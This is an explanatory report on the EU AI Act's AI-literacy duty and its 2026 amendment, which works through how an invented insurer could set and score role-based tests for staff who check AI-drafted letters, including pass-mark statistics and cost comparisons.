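Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 to organisations that develop AI systems or use them professionally. Whittaker's *AI literacy* quotes the original duty, which required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and anyone else who uses AI on their behalf. An insurer that outsources some of its letters would therefore have to consider the contractor's staff too.

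An amended version of the EU AI Act's literacy requirement came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The old wording already required only best efforts, so the change is smaller than it looks.

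The European Union says in the amending law that strict duties to reach a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every kind of organisation and increased the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. It also says that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of the rules and penalties.

The European Commission had wanted to remove the binding duty on companies altogether. In a presentation to member states, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), it objected that the duty was vague but enforceable by fines. It had considered keeping the duty without sanctions, but thought this would probably defeat the duty's purpose. When member states asked how to measure AI literacy, the Commission replied that the term covers too many people and purposes for specific requirements to suit everyone, and suggested more voluntary guidance. The final law kept a binding duty but contains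 no measure of literacy.

Critics think the EU is taking AI literacy too lightly. The European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* argues that enforcement after the fact can't replace a public that understands what AI can do and what to refuse. It cites the thousands of people who used the chatbot Grok to "nudify" images of women and children. But most of those people presumably knew what they were doing, so a lack of literacy was probably not the main problem.

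A stronger criticism is that the new wording makes it easier to avoid the question of what staff need to be able to do. Because the old version used the word "sufficient", an inspector could have asked whether the insurer's handlers knew enough to catch a wrongful refusal. But the Commission's guide to the old version, *AI Literacy* (2025), explains that employers had no duty to measure what their staff knew. An employer could probably have satisfied either version with a sensible course and an attendance list.

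The same guide recommends fitting the training to the staff, the system and its risks. Asking people to read the instructions may not be enough. Staff who write advertisements with ChatGPT should know that it can make things up, and staff assigned to check a system's output need skills suited to that system. Employers can keep their own training records and need no certificate. That didn't change when the Commission updated the guidance on the day the amendment took effect, according to *EU AI Act Article 4* (Clemens, 2026). The Commission also has a collection of more than 40 literacy programmes, but it warns in *AI talent, skills and literacy* that copying one doesn't automatically count as compliance. The amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

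In *AI literacy*, guidance that reflects the amendment, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur suggests starting with the basics, then covering the organisation's own systems, then training people for particular roles. It recommends recording each measure's content, length and participants, and regularly checking whether the measures met their objectives. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. After a wrongful refusal, an attendance list would be weak evidence that the handler could have recognised the error.

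National authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since 2 August 2026, though cases about literacy alone may be rare. Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* reports that a commissioner from the Irish regulator expected a literacy failure to raise or lower the penalty for another violation. The commissioner was referring to Article 4's original wording.

### Stricter rules for high-risk systems

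The AI Act demands more of the people who oversee high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing.

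These duties start on the same deferred dates as the Act's logging duties, in December 2027 and August 2028. They probably don't cover the insurer's letter-writing software, but the list of what an overseer needs is still useful. A competent handler may still fail because she has no authority to hold a letter or no time to read it.

The AI Act doesn't define competence or require a test of it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak standard, since a person can know about the bias and still approve a wrong draft. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal study, argues that the law's focus on providers leaves design and working conditions inadequately addressed as causes of the bias. It also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. It is easier to verify that someone catches errors in a test than that they are aware of a bias.

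### How pilots and security staff qualify

Aviation authorities require pilots to demonstrate their ability, and limit what they may do if they don't. An American private pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. A pilot licensed to fly a small propeller plane must train and pass a test on a particular type of airliner before flying it. European airlines generally check their pilots every six months on normal procedures and on emergencies such as an engine failure, usually in a simulator.

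Employers could copy aviation's principle that a new machine may require a new test, but the comparison has limits. An engine failure has a known correct response, which an examiner can watch for, whereas two experienced claims handlers may disagree about whether a letter is misleading. An aircraft type also stays in service for decades, while an office may get a new language model every few months. The safety of air travel does not prove that pilot tests work, because better aircraft, maintenance and air traffic control have also contributed to it.

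Computer security offers a model closer to office work. The American standards institute NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, which separates basic literacy training for all users from role-based training for people with particular duties. Organisations that follow it give the role-based training before granting access to a system, repeat it at set intervals, and update it when the system changes.

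The basic control calls for training but sets no pass mark. An employer could assign different AI courses to different jobs and still only be providing training, without testing what staff can do. The rules for pilots are stricter because permission to fly depends on what the pilot can do.

### From a decision to a test

An employer can work out a role's requirements in six steps:

1. **List the decisions that people in the role make with AI.** Ask them and watch them work, because a job description written before the AI arrived won't mention deciding whether to believe its summary of a claim.
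2. **State the failure to prevent.** "Misusing AI" is too vague to test. "Refusing a claim on a ground that the policy doesn't contain" is specific enough.
3. **Turn it into an ability that someone can observe.** An examiner can't see whether a handler understands hallucination, but can see whether she finds the invented ground when she has the draft and the policy in front of her.
4. **Test it in working conditions,** with the usual screen and the usual time.
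5. **Make some authority depend on the result.** Otherwise the test is only another record to file.
6. **Retest when the model or the task changes.**

After the second step, the employer should ask whether a design change, such as copying payouts straight from the claims database, would make a test unnecessary.

For the insurer, the steps might lead to these requirements:

| Role (invented insurer) | Decision | Failure to prevent | Ability to demonstrate | Authority that depends on it |
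|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Whether to send a draft | Sending a wrong refusal or settlement offer | Finds the errors with the claim file open, and accepts most sound drafts | Sending these letters without a second reader |
| Reviewer | Whether a letter that a handler accepted can go out | Missing the error that misled the handler | Finds errors that other handlers have accepted | Acting as second reader |
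| System owner | Whether to adopt a new model or switch one off | Adopting a model that makes costly letters worse | Compares error rates by kind of letter, and can stop the system | Approving updates |
| Manager | How much work to assign and how to judge it | Leaving no time for checks | Spots the problem in a staffing plan | Setting targets for AI-drafted letters |

The handler's test could contain 20 drafts with planted errors and 20 sound ones, in random order. At six minutes a draft, it would take four hours, which the insurer should spread over several sessions. Planting errors in daily work instead, at one a month, would take 20 months to produce 20 results per person. But half the drafts in the separate test contain errors, so handlers will probably be more alert than they are at work.

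The reviewer needs a harder test, made up of errors that handlers accepted in earlier audits, because those are the ones that reach her.

The system owner, who is responsible for the letter-writing software, could get audit results for two models and have to choose between them:

| Wrong drafts per month (invented) | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals (1,000) | 280 | 330 |
| All other letters (9,000) | 220 | 70 |
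| Total | 500 | 400 |

It would be better to use the new model for the other letters and keep the old one for refusals, which would leave 350 wrong drafts. An owner who looks only at the total would miss this and adopt the new model for everything. The test should also include a drill in which the owner switches the system off and handlers write letters by hand for an hour. The insurer may discover that only the supplier can switch the system off.

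Examiners could test the manager with a plan that gives each handler two hours a month to check 50 drafts, which allows 2.4 minutes per draft when a proper check takes six. They could also show her a dashboard on which acceptance has risen from 92% to 97% and ask what else she needs to know before calling this an improvement. Managers and system owners make too few such decisions for a reliable score, so two examiners should judge their answers against written criteria.

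After a model update, the insurer should audit some of the new drafts before it retests anyone. If the mistakes are of the same kinds as before, the old results are probably still useful. If a new kind appears, the insurer could first test 40 randomly chosen handlers on it, which would take 160 hours instead of the 800 needed for all 200.

### Choosing a pass mark

The pass mark should depend on what happens to people who fail. Suppose that when handlers fail, the insurer has a colleague read their draft refusals and settlement offers after them. An average handler gets 12.5 of these drafts a month, two of them wrong. As in the earlier examples, each reading costs £2, an accepted error £100 and a needless rejection £5. The second reader catches half of the errors that reach her, and each reader rejects 5% of the sound drafts they read.

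| Errors the handler catches (invented) | Errors the second reader stops, per month | Saving | Cost of second reading | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | £40 | £24 | £16 |
| 80% | 0.2 | £20 | £23 | −£3 |

A second reading is worth paying for when the handler catches 60% of errors, but not when the handler catches 80%. The break-even point is about 77%, so a pass mark of 16 out of 20 is reasonable. If an accepted error cost £200, the break-even point would rise to about 89% and the insurer would need a higher pass mark.

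However, 20 errors are too few to measure a person's ability accurately. If a handler has the same chance *p* of catching each error, her chance of catching at least 16 is:

chance of passing = sum, for k from 16 to 20, of [20! ÷ (k! × (20 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

The table compares this test with an easier one and a longer one:

| Errors the handler catches in the long run | Passes with 16 of 20 | Passes with 14 of 20 | Passes with 70 of 100 |
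|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 63% | 91% | 99% |
| 70% | 24% | 61% | 55% |
| 60% | 5% | 25% | 2% |

A handler who meets the standard exactly, by catching 80% of errors, still fails the test more than a third of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 14 would let most of these handlers pass, but it would also pass a quarter of those who catch only 60%. A test with 100 errors would separate the two groups well, but it would take each person at least ten hours, even if it included no sound drafts.

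Suppose half of the insurer's 200 handlers catch 80% of errors and the other half catch 60%. About 68 people would pass, 63 of them from the better half. But 37 of the 132 who failed would also be from the better half. Passing is therefore fairly good evidence of skill in this group, but failing is a poor reason to punish anyone. A mistaken failure costs the insurer about £3 a month when the only consequence is a second reading, but it would be far more serious if failing led to dismissal.

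Allowing a second attempt raises the chance of passing from 63% to 86% for a handler who catches 80% of errors, and from 5% to 10% for one who catches 60%. Each attempt needs new drafts so that people can't pass by remembering the answers.

The test includes sound drafts so that people can't pass by rejecting drafts indiscriminately. A handler who rejected four drafts in five at random would find 16 or more errors 63% of the time, as often as the skilled handler. If she also had to accept at least 14 of the 20 sound drafts, she would almost never pass. A typical member of team B, who catches 85% of errors and rejects 20% of sound drafts, would meet both conditions about three quarters of the time.

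The insurer should find out how its staff perform before announcing the standard. If all 200 handlers caught 60% of errors, as team A does, about ten would pass, and only by luck. The tool or the time allowed for checking would then be a more likely cause of the 190 failures than the handlers themselves. The insurer should try showing the relevant page of the claim file beside each draft before it tests everyone again.

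### Courses and role requirements compared

| | One course for everyone | Requirements by role |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence produced | Who attended, and perhaps quiz results | What people in each job can do when tested |
| Handlers' time at the invented insurer | 400 hours for a two-hour course | 800 hours for a four-hour test, plus retests |
| Fairness | Equal treatment, whatever people already know | A standard that fits the job, with some results due to luck |
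| Hidden use | Reaches people whose AI use nobody knows about | Misses uses that nobody listed |
| Burden on small firms | Light, since free courses exist | Heavy, since someone has to write and mark the tests |

Either approach could pay for itself by preventing a small share of errors. At £20 an hour, the course costs £8,000 in staff time and the handlers' test £16,000. Handlers accept 2,400 wrong drafts a year. If each costs £100, the course would have to prevent about 3% of them to cover its cost, and the test about 7%. These figures exclude preparation costs. How many errors the test prevents depends on what the insurer does with the results. The course might prevent more errors for less money, but the insurer could not tell from attendance records whether it had.

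Role requirements are unfair if they apply only to the most junior staff. A handler who loses the right to send refusals alone has good reason to complain if their manager never had to show that the workload was feasible. Time limits also need care, because someone with dyslexia may check letters accurately but slowly. Test results are personal data, so the legal limits on monitoring records apply to them too.

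Hidden use is the weak point of role requirements because the insurer can only set tests for uses it knows about. A handler who drafts letters with AI on her own phone may pass a test on the official tool. In the West Midlands Police case, where Copilot use was apparently unauthorised, a list of approved AI tasks would probably have left out the search that produced the false match. A general course can at least tell everybody which uses to disclose and why a claim needs a source, though people may not follow that advice.

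A badly chosen penalty for failing the test could increase hidden use. If handlers who failed lost access to the official tool, some would probably turn to a free chatbot, and the insurer would lose its record of their drafts. It is safer to let them keep the tool and have a second person review their drafts.

Very small firms can't realistically test every role. Clemens suggests that a freelancer keep a one-page note of the AI tools used, their risks and the precautions taken, along with a dated record of what they have learned. These records may satisfy the law, but they don't show whether the freelancer catches errors. Freelancers can't test themselves on errors they planted, but they could exchange a few drafts containing planted errors with a colleague in the same trade. A trade association could also write one set of test drafts for hundreds of members. The Commission could include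 such sets among the practical examples it now has to publish, which would help small firms more than another list of courses.

None of the training trials by Puppart and Aru, Farach and colleagues, or Ho and colleagues compared these two approaches, and neither did the physician trial. They measured how people behaved after training, but nobody's authority at work depended on a test. The case for role requirements therefore rests on indirect evidence. Physicians remained susceptible to flawed advice after 20 hours of training, and airport screeners who did better on projected threats also did better in covert tests. This evidence supports testing people to learn what they can do, but it doesn't show that tests lead to fewer wrong letters.

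The insurer could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning half its teams to the course alone and half to the course and the test, with second reading for handlers who fail. The course-only teams would need the same number of hours of second reading, spread over randomly chosen handlers. Otherwise, any improvement in the tested teams could come entirely from the second reading.
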